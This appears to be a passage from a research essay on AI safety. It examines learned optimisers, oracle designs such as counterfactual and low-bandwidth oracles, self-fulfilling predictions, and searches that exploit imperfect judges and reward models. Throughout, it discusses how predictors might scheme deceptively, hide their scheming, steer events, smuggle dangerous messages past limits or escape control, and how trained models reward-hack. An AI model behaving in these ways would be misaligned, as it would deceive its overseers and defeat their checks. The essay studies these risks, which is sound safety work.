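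The agent's objective also differs slightly from its reward. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so a long route should be worth less than a short one. Yet the values that represent a route in the network don't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route finishes growing first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer one. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but nobody intended it, and finding it required an unusually thorough analysis of a network with only 1.29 million parameters.

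None of these studies compares the same network trained with and without a hand-written search, so we can't use them to estimate how much a hand-written search reduces the pressure on the network to learn its own. They do show that a network can learn to plan without being explicitly trained to, even when the system already includes a hand-written search.

### What developers build now

Some robot planners use a hand-written search over a learned world model. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from video to predict how a scene will change, and a version trained further on about 60 hours of robot recordings can predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. The user gives the planner a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. A hand-written procedure samples many possible movements, gets a prediction for each, and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the picture.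 It repeats this several times, sampling near the best movements so far, before the arm moves.

The objective here is a distance between two representations. It is very easy to locate, but what it measures depends on what the network has learned to represent. The planner also has no learned heuristic for proposing movements. It can work without one because it plans only a short way ahead, and people supply pictures of the intermediate stages for longer tasks.

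Most language-model agents have very little hand-written search. A typical scaffold carries out whatever command the model chooses, without comparing plans itself, and much of the model's skill at choosing comes from reinforcement learning. Sandmann and colleagues point out that this is similar to Leela, in that the model guides a search through possible chains of reasoning and reinforcement learning then trains it to produce the successful ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly in this way, learned to notice and correct its own mistakes.

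Someone who inspected such a scaffold would learn almost nothing about what the agent will pursue. And if a developer used one of today's leading models as the oracle in a hand-written search, that oracle would already have had a great deal of training in how to act.

### Can anyone rule out a learned optimiser?

Developers who want the hand-written search to control the agent's behaviour could make the learned parts too simple to run a search of their own. Hubinger and colleagues thought that penalising running time would discourage learned optimisers, and that giving the learned parts a memory would make them more likely. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a learned optimiser.

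Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, explains in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) why this may not work. A table of answers contains nothing that resembles thought, but it needs an entry for every possible input, so it quickly becomes larger than an algorithm that works the answers out. A penalty on size therefore favours the algorithm. Both Hubinger and Kosoy have since proposed counterexamples to the conjecture. A stricter limit on computation might only delay a harmful computation, because a system that runs for years can spread it over all that time. Developers could prevent this by giving the heuristic no memory. However, Leela's network, which has only 15 layers and carries nothing over from one position to the next, still looks several moves ahead.

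Demski's main objection applies to the whole strategy of closing off routes one at a time. The 2019 paper offered several stories about how a learned optimiser might arise, and Demski found that people treated them as a list of requirements. If a system had no varied environment, say, or no reward to pursue, they assumed it would have no inner alignment problem. But the stories were only meant to make the problem plausible, and blocking one of them isn't evidence that no other route exists. The underlying argument is much more general:

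1. A rich space of possible networks contains some harmful optimisers, even if they are rare.
2. Training narrows this space to the tiny fraction of networks that score very well.
3. Some of the harmful optimisers score very well.
4. So there is some chance that training will select one.

Writing the search by hand changes what the network has to do to score well, but all four steps can still hold. Developers need a positive argument that the chance is very small, and Demski thinks such arguments exist in hardly any settings. Few safety measures in any field would meet this very high standard. It seems right for a plan promoted mainly as removing the problem, but less so for one that only claims to reduce it.

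Rohin Shah doubts that a trained system has an inner objective separate from its abilities, which both sides of this argument assume. In the 2019 discussion, Shah argued that a large enough bundle of heuristics could reach any level of performance without search. A reader replied with an invented game in which players add letters to a string and a cryptographic function scrambles it after every turn. The scrambling leaves no patterns for a heuristic to learn, so a player has to search. Shah accepted this and limited the claim to realistic tasks, but admitted that "realistic" still needed a definition. Shah also expected the best agent for a given amount of computation to be a learned network with a small hand-written search on top, which is a fair description of Leela.

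Shah thought that a system able to apply its abilities to unfamiliar problems may still not pursue a single goal in all of them. People seem to be like this. Someone may set out to raise a family, then decide that public service is more fulfilling, with no fixed objective behind both choices. Another reader worried that an AI like this could follow its developers' rules for years and then change its mind. Shah agreed that such systems might be more dangerous than the 2019 paper's optimisers, or safer, and said the point was only to predict what training would produce.

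The evidence from games mostly supports Shah. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes exists only in how quickly routes grow, and isn't stored as a value anywhere. In Leela, two outputs of the same network disagree: in 97% of the puzzles where caution overrode the right move, the value output gave a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy preferred. This makes a learned heuristic harder to check than the 2019 paper supposed. Developers could correctly conclude that a heuristic contains no hidden objective, and it could still steer their search in a direction nobody chose.

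## Could the oracle itself be pursuing a goal?

Unlike a chess heuristic, which has one narrow job, the oracle in these plans has to answer questions about people, machines and events of almost every kind, so it will probably be the largest learned part of the agent. It could bring in an unwanted goal in three ways. Training might produce an optimiser inside it. Its predictions might change the events they describe, so that it could reduce its error by steering those events. Or, even if it predicts honestly, it might have to predict another agent, whose aims would then shape its answers.

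### A planner inside the predictor

The 2019 paper on learned optimisers took most of its examples from reinforcement learning, but a reader of the online version suggested that an oracle trained on sufficiently varied data could become a learned optimiser too. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an instalment of the paper, supports this suggestion by arguing that varied environments favour a learned search. Few environments are more varied than everything people might ask about. Leela's policy is a small example, since it learned to look ahead just from predicting the results of a search.

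Planning in order to predict is harmless in itself, but a more ambitious argument is that it could lead to a dangerous goal. A capable predictor makes a huge number of internal choices, such as which inputs to attend to, which calculations to do first and when to stop and answer. Training shapes all these choices to serve accuracy. On this argument, if the predictor later becomes able to do something new, such as break into other computers for more processing power, it would naturally use that ability for accuracy too. In the extreme case, a system that predicts what a camera will show could seize the camera and feed it a blank image forever, so that its predictions are always correct.

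Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, trace a version of this argument to Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness*. It is one of six arguments they try to rebut, all for the claim that an advanced AI trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. In reply, they suppose that one part of the network, a planner, directs the attention of the rest. To choose well, the planner needs to model only how its choices affect the current calculation, up to the point where the network outputs its prediction. A model in which those choices also affect the outside world needs an extra link between the network's internal activity and that world, and the network has never observed such a link. Both models fit the network's experience equally well, so training should favour the simpler one, which does not include the possibility of the planner seizing a camera.

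This is a good reason not to expect an ordinary predictor to behave like a burglar, but a weaker one when an oracle's answers decide what an agent does. If people ask such an oracle what will happen after they act on its answer, it must model the effects of its own output to be accurate, and those effects are much of what the simpler model leaves out.

A predictor could also be deceptively aligned, like Hubinger's model whose goal was green arrows. In an online debate, a critic argued that training would weaken this scheming while it still only partly worked. Before the predictor could reliably tell training from deployment, it would sometimes mistake training for deployment, give an answer chosen for its effect, and lose accuracy. The other side replied that a predictor too weak to scheme would just predict, and that by the time it understood its situation, it would know how to hide its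 scheming. The critic answered that the training score also doesn't rule out a predictor that crashes or displays a picture of a paperclip whenever it is out of training, yet nobody expects one.

The critic is right to ask why training would select a schemer, since Demski's argument in the last section shows only that it could. Cohen and Hutter add a reason why it might not. During training, the scheming part of an imitator contributes nothing except its approval of whatever the honest part computes, and "a rock could do that." The network would imitate better if training used the scheming part's parameters for something else. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends partly on how developers design the network.

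### Predictions that make themselves true

*Predictors as Agents* describes a system that watches an AI lab through a video camera and predicts what the camera will show next. If the predictions can affect what happens in the lab, they also affect the data that will be used to score them. To see when this matters, write m for the predictor now in use and P<sub>m</sub> for the distribution of situations y and outcomes x that arise while it is in use. The average loss of any predictor μ on that data is

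L<sub>m</sub>(μ) = E<sub>(x,y)∼P<sub>m</sub></sub>[L(μ(y), x)].

If developers collect data while m is running and train a successor on it, P<sub>m</sub> stays fixed, and the successor can reduce its loss only by describing the data better. But if they judge each predictor by how well it predicts the world it helps to create, they are minimising L<sub>μ</sub>(μ), and a predictor can also score well by making the world easier to predict.

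Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, they hold back and the chance is 10%. If it announces 90%, they invest and the chance is 90%. When a forecast p makes itself true, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 in both cases. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either answer, and whatever breaks the tie also determines the startup's chance of success.

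With other numbers, one answer would be more accurate than the other, but for a reason the founder wouldn't care about. If the two self-fulfilling forecasts were 2% and 70%, their expected errors would be about 0.02 and 0.21. A predictor that searched for the answer with the lowest error would give the 2% forecast, which would ruin the company.

Ordinary retraining doesn't search in this way. Its outcome depends on the first forecast, and nothing selects for predictability. Under Heitzig's formula for how people react to forecasts, a forecast of 40% leads to a 31% chance of success. If a successor learns from that result and announces 31%, the chance drops to 23%, and further rounds bring it down towards 10%. If the first forecast had been 85%, the chance would have risen gradually towards 90%. A developer who deployed a hundred predictors and kept the one with the smallest error would be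 selecting for predictability. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that ranks predictors by the consequences of deploying them, which rules this out. If several self-fulfilling answers remain, their scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit.

Controlling the training signal may not stop a predictor from steering events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a predictor could still do so if it runs a search itself, by design or because it learned to, and picks predictions by the score it expects. The paper proposes making predictors compete, so that one gains only what another loses. Making the startup more predictable would then reduce both predictors' errors and leave neither ahead. This removes the incentive to steer for a predictor pursuing a high score, but not for one pursuing something else.

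An agent's questions help by fixing the action in advance. When the hospital program asks what the average wait will be if the manager hires two nurses, the answer can't change the result by changing what people do. But it can still change which action the program chooses, and only the forecast for that action can be checked against what happens. A predictor that steered towards low error could therefore make every uncertain option look bad. If the program chose to close the emergency department, for example, the predictor could confidently forecast a wait of zero minutes.

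Heitzig's own remedy is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the chance of success after people hear the set C and act on it. The oracle must report the smallest set for which

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

In other words, the set contains exactly the chances that could result from people acting on some part of the answer. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists, so the oracle has nothing to choose. If the oracle may report only intervals, then under some assumptions about how people react, its answer is the interval between the chance of success if it says nothing and the value that repeated forecasting would reach. If those are 40% and 10%, the answer is 10% to 40%. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but its answer here would be 10% to 90%, which would hardly help the founder.

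A hand-written search can use such answers, though two actions may have overlapping intervals, and the programmers then need a rule for ranking them, such as comparing the worst value in each. But people would choose that rule and could read it. Training the oracle to estimate f is harder, because it has to predict the reaction to every answer it might give, and the programmers can observe only the reaction to the answer it gave.

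### Predicting an agent with plans of its own

An oracle with no goal of its own can still help someone else pursue theirs. In a comment on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Wentworth imagines a Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate any AI that tries to predict him. If people ask the oracle what Nefarious will do, an informative answer depends on what he decides, so he can use the answer to influence them. An uninformative answer is useless, and although people could avoid asking, they may need to know what he is going to do.

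Wentworth calls this a failure of outer alignment because nobody has worked out what the oracle should say in such a case. If developers could specify that, a perfect search for the specified answer would be safe. On this view, bad training data and a bad objective are the same problem, since swapping the "true" and "false" labels in the data has the same effect as swapping them in the objective. Demski replied that the problem can be inner and outer at once, and that someone has to keep hostile optimisers out of the predictor's assumptions whatever the problem is called. Both agree that accurate prediction is not a safe objective for every question, which is the main point for a developer.

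*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains how developers could run into this without asking about a villain. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" would record, where the cameras are the processes that turn events in the world into training data. A prompt is an observation, and the model infers what probably led to it. If the prompt mentions that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. If the model's training data showed that he grew up there, it might infer an earthquake instead.

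Suppose developers want help with a hard research problem, so they prompt the model with the opening of a brilliant paper and let it predict the rest. Its prediction depends on who it infers wrote the paper. In an invented example, the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the author being a hostile AI posing as a person, and it puts such an AI at 50 times as likely as a person to write something this good. The probability that the author is the AI then rises to about 34%. For an even better paper, where the AI is 1,000 times as likely to have written it, the probability is 91%. The better the paper the developers ask for, the more likely they are to get text written as a hostile AI would write it, even though the model is only predicting.

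Hubinger and colleagues hope to avoid this with prompts that make a human author much more likely. But developers can condition only on observations, such as the text of a page, and not on the fact of who wrote it. A deceptive AI would also put a human name and an old date at the top of the page. This is another reason to stop near human level, since a request for work that a good researcher could have done is only weak evidence of any other author.

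In a stranger version, due to Christiano, the threat comes from intelligent beings in another universe rather than a hostile AI on Earth. One possible explanation of a predictor's data is that such beings are broadcasting it. Their broadcast might match our world exactly until some critical moment, then include a false prediction that leads people to build an AI that serves the beings. "Beings pursuing their interests" is a short description, so a predictor that favours simple explanations might give this one significant weight. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from all the worlds worth influencing, then pick the right place in it to copy data from, so it is simpler to suppose that the data comes directly from such a world. Christiano claims only that his argument may apply to the systems people will build, and nobody can calculate the description lengths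 that would settle the matter.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs that should be safe even if the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, seeks reward, and could send at least one message that would get people to release it. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic.

In the counterfactual oracle, chance decides whether anyone will read an answer. Usually people do, but only after they have shut the oracle down with no reward. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. If F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a rule that gives the highest expected score to an honest forecast, and I<sub>E</sub> is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

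R = I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o).

The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so a persuasive message can't increase its reward. It does best by reporting the expected value of F in a world where its answer stays hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When the public saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. So if a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, it made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in erasures but not in the other cases. For that company, a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once announced, but the network was not trained to find it.

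This is the design's main drawback, even for a single question. Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows its premise is false, because the premise is that nobody reads it. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. The people in the predicted world might also behave unusually, because they asked a question and got no reply.

Erasures are a much bigger problem when an agent asks thousands of questions. The planner from the last section scored 1,024 plans before each decision. If 1% of its questions end in erasure, it loses about ten scores per decision, which is probably tolerable. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow a batch of questions to share one erasure, in which case the planner loses all its scores for 1% of decisions. But the automatic system has to compare the forecast with an outcome, and a plan that nobody carries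 out has no outcome. In their example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors actually test it when there is an erasure.

The planner can carry out at most one of its 1,024 plans. To teach the oracle about the others, developers would have to carry out plans chosen without its advice, including bad ones. In the hospital example, they might choose plans by lottery, which would occasionally mean sending the ambulances to the next town. Developers could use simulations or past records instead, but they would again be relying on the oracle's skill carrying over to new situations.

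Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people follow the second one's answer. An agent that keeps planning asks nearly the same question every few minutes, so developers might have to keep it silent after an erasure until they know the outcome. The design also doesn't protect against Dr Nefarious, who only needs the oracle to predict him accurately, which it is rewarded for doing, and doesn't need anyone to read the scored answers.

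### Choosing from a short list

The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can say. It must choose from a list of answers that developers consider safe, possibly just "yes" and "no". To allow more varied answers, developers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only answers shorter than that.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of possible answers doesn't prevent self-fulfilling ones, because a one-word answer can be enough to make a startup fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. For questions whose answers are hard to check, such as which research project on a list is most promising, they suggest that a funder pay for the oracle's choice and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much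 better its choice turns out.

The limit on length applies to everything the oracle sends before anyone has checked it. Suppose developers trust messages of up to five bits and have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They can't safely get half the answer from each of two oracles, because the halves could be harmless separately but dangerous together. They have to check the first half and settle its reward before they ask for the second. The oracle also must not care about rewards for later questions, or it might spread a dangerous message over several individually harmless answers.

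Christiano's program is an extreme case. It takes only one bit from each answer, but together the 1,600 bits of its email can encode any message of that length. If developers spent a day checking each bit, checking them all would take more than four years.

A hand-written search does better here. If programmers write a list of 1,024 plans themselves and nobody reads the oracle's scores, the only information that leaves the machine is the choice of plan, which is ten bits. People can also vet all the plans in advance. Karnofsky's simple loop has these advantages over designs in which the oracle writes the plan. But they are lost once a learned heuristic starts proposing plans, and the limit on information weakens with use, since a hundred such decisions add up to 1,000 bits.

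### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

These remedies are for an oracle that would escape if it could, and many researchers doubt that training on prediction would produce one. Hubinger and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that predictors pose "the easiest inner alignment" problem they know of, because the objective is so simple. They consider careful prompting the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from such models. This depends on the predictor being myopic, meaning it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never gives a worse answer now to make later ones easier.

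Others have asked why safe non-agentic AI should be hard. One commenter argued that developers can prevent self-fulfilling prophecies by never letting a model's output influence its training data. In this view, the remaining difficulty would be getting true answers instead of flattering ones, and most of the rest of the alignment problem would disappear because the AI wouldn't be an agent. Another commenter replied that a superintelligent predictor could work out that self-fulfilling answers exist without having seen an example. It surely could, but that doesn't show that training would give it any reason to use them.

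Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI that took total control over humanity and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A reader objected that nobody knows what people would do with that much power, so the training data contains little evidence about it. The reader still thought imitation was probably safe, because it was unlikely to give an AI such power.

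The remaining arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject are about what an imitator might learn by mistake. One is that an imitator may learn "achieve this goal" because it is a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would". They answer that people never take over the world just to make sure of a result, and that an advanced imitator would learn this. In another, from a short story by Gwern, a model concludes that its own text is the origin story of a superintelligence and continues it accordingly. But a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author's story wouldn't contain a working plan.

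Yudkowsky argues that anything able to simulate a person making plans must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may contain a planning routine, but point out that the routine only returns a plan. If it plans an email that orders computer parts, no parts arrive until something sends the email. This is a fair reply for an imitator on its own, but in an oracle-then-agent design, the scaffold is there to send the email. The imitator's plans might be no more dangerous than a person's, but the search on top of it looks for plans that score better than the ones people would have thought of. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with AIs that plan over the long term to be as competent as possible, which they think regulators will need to restrict.

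A predictor can offer little protection once developers build an agent from it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examine the usual way of making a language model into an agent. Developers start with a purely predictive model and train it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from what the predictor would have done. The paper shows theoretically that this penalty doesn't reliably restrain an advanced agent, and it reports signs of the same problem in a language model trained this way. The penalty is larger for behaviour the predictor rates as less probable. But in an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has little basis for predicting what a trustworthy person would do, so it gives even strange actions some probability. An action with a probability of one in 1,000 carries a penalty of only about ten bits, which a large enough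 reward easily outweighs.

The optimism of Hubinger and colleagues doesn't extend to hand-written planning either. An agent that always takes the action for which its predictor forecasts the most happy people on camera may choose an action that only makes people look happy. Similarly, a predictor may correctly forecast that a camera will keep showing a diamond in its vault because a thief is going to put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. Hubinger and colleagues agree that using a predictor directly for planning would probably require some access to its information about the world beyond what the camera shows, and they concentrate on other uses. The proposals in this family do use predictors for planning, and an accurate forecast of what the camera will show would give the thief's plan a high score.

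## What happens when a strong search is run against a human-level judge?

The search can select the thief's plan even though no part of the system has a goal of its own. The predictor forecasts honestly, and the search runs exactly as programmed. But the search keeps whichever plan scores highest, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. A longer search finds more plans of both kinds.

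A judge with human-level ability will misjudge plans about as often as a person would. That error rate may be tolerable when it compares three options for a hospital, but the ten-step search described earlier chooses from ten billion plans.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose the judge's errors are moderate and scattered. Each plan's true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the judge's error independently follows the same distribution, and the score is their sum. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score. The best score among ten plans averages about 2.18, so the top-scoring plan's expected true value is about 1.09. Among a million plans, the best score averages about 6.88, and the top-scoring plan's expected true value is about 3.44.

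The judge overrates the second winner by 3.44, but that plan is still far better than the best of ten. Errors like these mostly waste effort. If they were three times as spread out as the true values, the winner of a million-plan search would have an expected true value of about 1.54, which a perfect judge could get by searching only ten plans.

Now suppose that one plan in a million fools the judge completely. It outscores every ordinary plan but is really worth 0, the same as an average one. The chance that *n* plans include at least one such plan is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>n</sup>.

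| Plans searched | Expected value if no plan fools the judge | Chance of a plan that does | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.001% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.75 | 99.995% | 0.0 |

The expected value peaks when the search covers around 50,000 plans and then collapses. The winning score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the scores would see steady improvement. If a plan that fools the judge is a disaster worth −1,000, the peak comes much sooner, and searching 1,000 plans is already worse than searching 100.

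A long search against an imperfect judge isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is then wrong, but the judge still ranks the plans perfectly. The danger comes from large errors on the plans the search favours.

### Evidence from planners and reward models

Planners that run a hand-written search over a learned world model do find such errors. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners of the same general type as V-JEPA 2's. The most common one tries 300 sequences of actions in each round and keeps the 30 that score best. On a task that involved getting through a door between two rooms, its current plan worked on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

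The experiments covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. In the door task failures, the planner exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images, although it had not been instructed to look for such errors.

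*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot arm whose world model predicted that the arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp missed. A better search can't fix this, because the missed grasp is a good plan according to the model's predictions. After the researchers retrained the model on the planner's failures, success on the harder version of the task rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. They can't yet predict when the problem will recur.

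A more powerful search method doesn't always exploit a model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the returns that several planners predicted with the returns they got. Every planner overestimated its returns by nearly the same amount. One method follows the model's gradients, which could steer it towards the model's errors, but combining it with sampling exploited the model no more than sampling alone. The overestimates grew somewhat with the length of the plan.

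*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another that is actually better. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible behaviours is large. The result is less serious than it sounds, because the definition counts even reversals that make little difference. If small reversals don't count, the paper can guarantee safety for plans that extend only a short way ahead.

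For language models, the judge is usually a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In 2023, Gao and colleagues had a large reward model stand in for people, and found that true quality first rises as a system optimises against a smaller judge, then stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the judge's training data. They treat optimisation as choosing among normally distributed answers, much as in the first example above, and show that the gain in true quality is at most

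σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality, M is the number of comparisons the judge has learned from, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. K measures how hard the system optimises, and is about log N − 1 when it picks the best of N answers. Once K exceeds the term containing M, more search can't raise this limit.

In the experiments, judges trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons chose among up to 8,192 answers. As the theory predicts, the highest true quality each judge could reach grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons it was trained on. By this formula, doubling that quality for a judge trained on 1,000 comparisons would take roughly a trillion comparisons.

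Training a model against a flawed judge can quickly make it worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained for 476 steps. In a small held-out test, its accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while its reward rose. By the end, its accuracy on 320 held-out questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and its answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Developers can retrain the judge on fresh feedback during training, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

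### Should an agent aim for a good verdict at all?

Alex Turner, whose objection to the inner/outer split came up earlier, thinks the trouble lies in the design itself. He imagines a mother who can choose whether her son cares about working hard or about choosing plans that she would rate as hard work. At first, the son would behave the same either way. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym. A son who cares about her ratings starts to spend time there. If he becomes intelligent enough, he finds some bizarre plan that his model of her rates at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a plan.

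A search over all possible plans has to consider the ones that most mislead the judge, even if the judge is a purely mathematical function inside the agent, with no physical device to tamper with. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that is secure against an agent of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the judge is reasonably smarter than the agent. He doesn't expect making both smarter together to help, because judging a plan isn't easier than producing one when the producer is trying to exploit the judge. He makes an exception for an agent that picks from a few actions or from plans people wrote.

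Rohin Shah replied that Turner's alternative has a version of the same problem. Trainers who want an agent to care about diamonds may accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and a capable agent will then pursue pictures just as hard. Another commenter, Charles Foster, thought Turner's alternative was still better because it only requires the agent to care about diamonds. The other design requires the agent to care about the judge's verdicts and the judge to withstand everything the agent can think of. Shah answered that both difficulties arise because people can't accurately evaluate the plans an AI produces. If they could, they could build a sound judge, and if they can't, they will reward the wrong motives in training. They eventually agreed that it isn't obvious which design is better, though Foster still leaned towards Turner's.

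Shah's reply is a good defence of judges in general, but it doesn't defend a hand-written search. The loop in an oracle-then-agent plan only searches for a high verdict, so Turner's criticism applies to it directly. Turner's alternative is also hard to use in these plans because it requires training an agent to care about the right things, which the hand-written search was supposed to make unnecessary.

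The agent might instead treat its own judge as fallible. Foster pointed out that an exhaustive planner predicts what would happen if it carried out a given plan, but not what would happen if it chose plans by a given method. If it did, it could foresee that an exhaustive search would return a plan that fools its judge, and search differently. Shah objected that an agent can consider its judge mistaken only if something else in the agent supplies a different standard. Foster agreed, and suggested that the standard might come from what the agent cares about. If the judge consists of a predictor and a rule for scoring outcomes, an agent that cares about the score of the *actual* outcome has a reason to correct its predictor, whereas an agent that cares about the *predicted* score has a reason to exploit it.

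Programmers could write some of this caution into the search. In the first example, the program should halve every score. This doesn't change which plan wins, but it stops the program from choosing an overrated plan over a safe option whose value is known. In the second example, suppose the plans that fool the judge all score above 8. A score that high is then about 130 times as likely to come from one of them as from an ordinary plan, so the program should reject any plan that scores above 8. But this works only if the programmers know how often the judge fails and by how much. Turner warns that a wide search will also find the flaws in their assumptions about this.

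Tian and colleagues' results suggest that this information is hard to get from the model itself. They tested how well different measures distinguished failed plans from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 on the door task. No measure based only on the model's predictions scored above 0.63 on either of the two tasks they examined.

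A check based on different information worked much better. A small network was trained to look at consecutive predicted states and estimate the actions that would lead from one to the next. The planner then penalised plans whose actions didn't match the estimate. On the door task, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, while planning time increased by 0.2%. The search now optimises against the check too, so a stronger search may find bad plans that also pass the check.

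### Searching less

If long searches cause the trouble, developers can limit them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions an extremely capable agent that maximises a fixed, imperfect score for outcomes does worse than one that acts at random. It also proves "Goldilocks' law", which states that a suitable score combined with the right amount of optimisation can beat doing nothing useful.

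In the simplest case Marklund and colleagues consider, learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. If only one outcome in a thousand is acceptable and one in a million is attainable, the score must contain at least 8.5 million bits of information about what people want, or only about a megabyte, to give a 90% chance of an acceptable result. They expect realistic figures to be vastly larger, since describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and they argue that generalising between similar outcomes is unlikely to help enough. The claim about generalising is the most doubtful step for a judge built from an oracle, which might know a lot about outcomes that nobody has described to it.

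One way to limit a search is to pick at random from the good plans instead of taking the best. In the second example, the program could try random plans and stop at the first that scores above 3. About 1.7% of plans do, so this takes around 59 tries on average. The chosen plan has an expected value of about 1.75 and a one in 17,000 chance of fooling the judge, however many plans exist. Raising the threshold to 6 increases the expected value to about 2.9, but it also raises the chance of fooling the judge to one in 12.

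Developers give up the best plans in return for this safety, and they also have to decide what "random" means. If the program strings together arbitrary actions, almost none of the results will cure a disease, so the threshold for a hard task has to be extreme. If it samples from plans that people might have thought of, it will rarely do much better than people. And if a learned heuristic proposes the plans, the heuristic determines which acceptable one comes first. (Programmers can also set a threshold for predicted harm, as the guardrail in the Scientist AI design does.)

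Satisficing means accepting any result that is good enough. This is a weak limit on its own, because a plan that maximises the score is also good enough. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, therefore has its agents aim to hit a target exactly on average. If a shop sells apples in packs of three and the target is four, the agent buys one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3. At every step, the agent uses a hard-coded rule to calculate the highest and lowest totals it can still reach, then chooses randomly between an action that would overshoot the target and one that would undershoot it, with probabilities set to keep the average on target.

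The project proves that this meets the target on average if the world model predicts correctly, the assumption that failed on the door task. Even then, individual outcomes can be extreme. An agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, so SatisfIA adds separate criteria for choosing moderate actions. Its agents give up any benefit beyond the target, and someone has to be able to express the task as a number.

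*How to safely use an optimizer* describes a method for using an optimiser that people don't trust. They specify what makes an answer acceptable, then use a random hash function to sort all possible answers into *m* groups and allow only answers from one group. Suppose there are 10<sup>12</sup> acceptable answers, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and *m* is 10<sup>8</sup>. The chance that the allowed group contains any dangerous answer is at most one in 100,000, yet it should contain about 10,000 acceptable ones. This makes the search much harder, because the optimiser has to find an answer that is both acceptable and in the right group. People also have to choose *m* without knowing how many dangerous answers there are. If no answer comes back and they reduce *m*, a deceptive optimiser may have withheld an answer to make them do so.

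Gwern objected that dangerous answers aren't rare. In his example, people ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer and check the result carefully. Nothing in the plan looks suspicious, but no step sets a password on the databases. Within hours, outsiders have copied the oracle and removed its safety training. The oracle didn't plan this; secure systems take deliberate work, and nobody had asked for it. The post's author replied that ordinary security is much easier than defending against a superintelligent adversary, and that people could keep the oracle off the internet and carry out the plan on other machines. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway.

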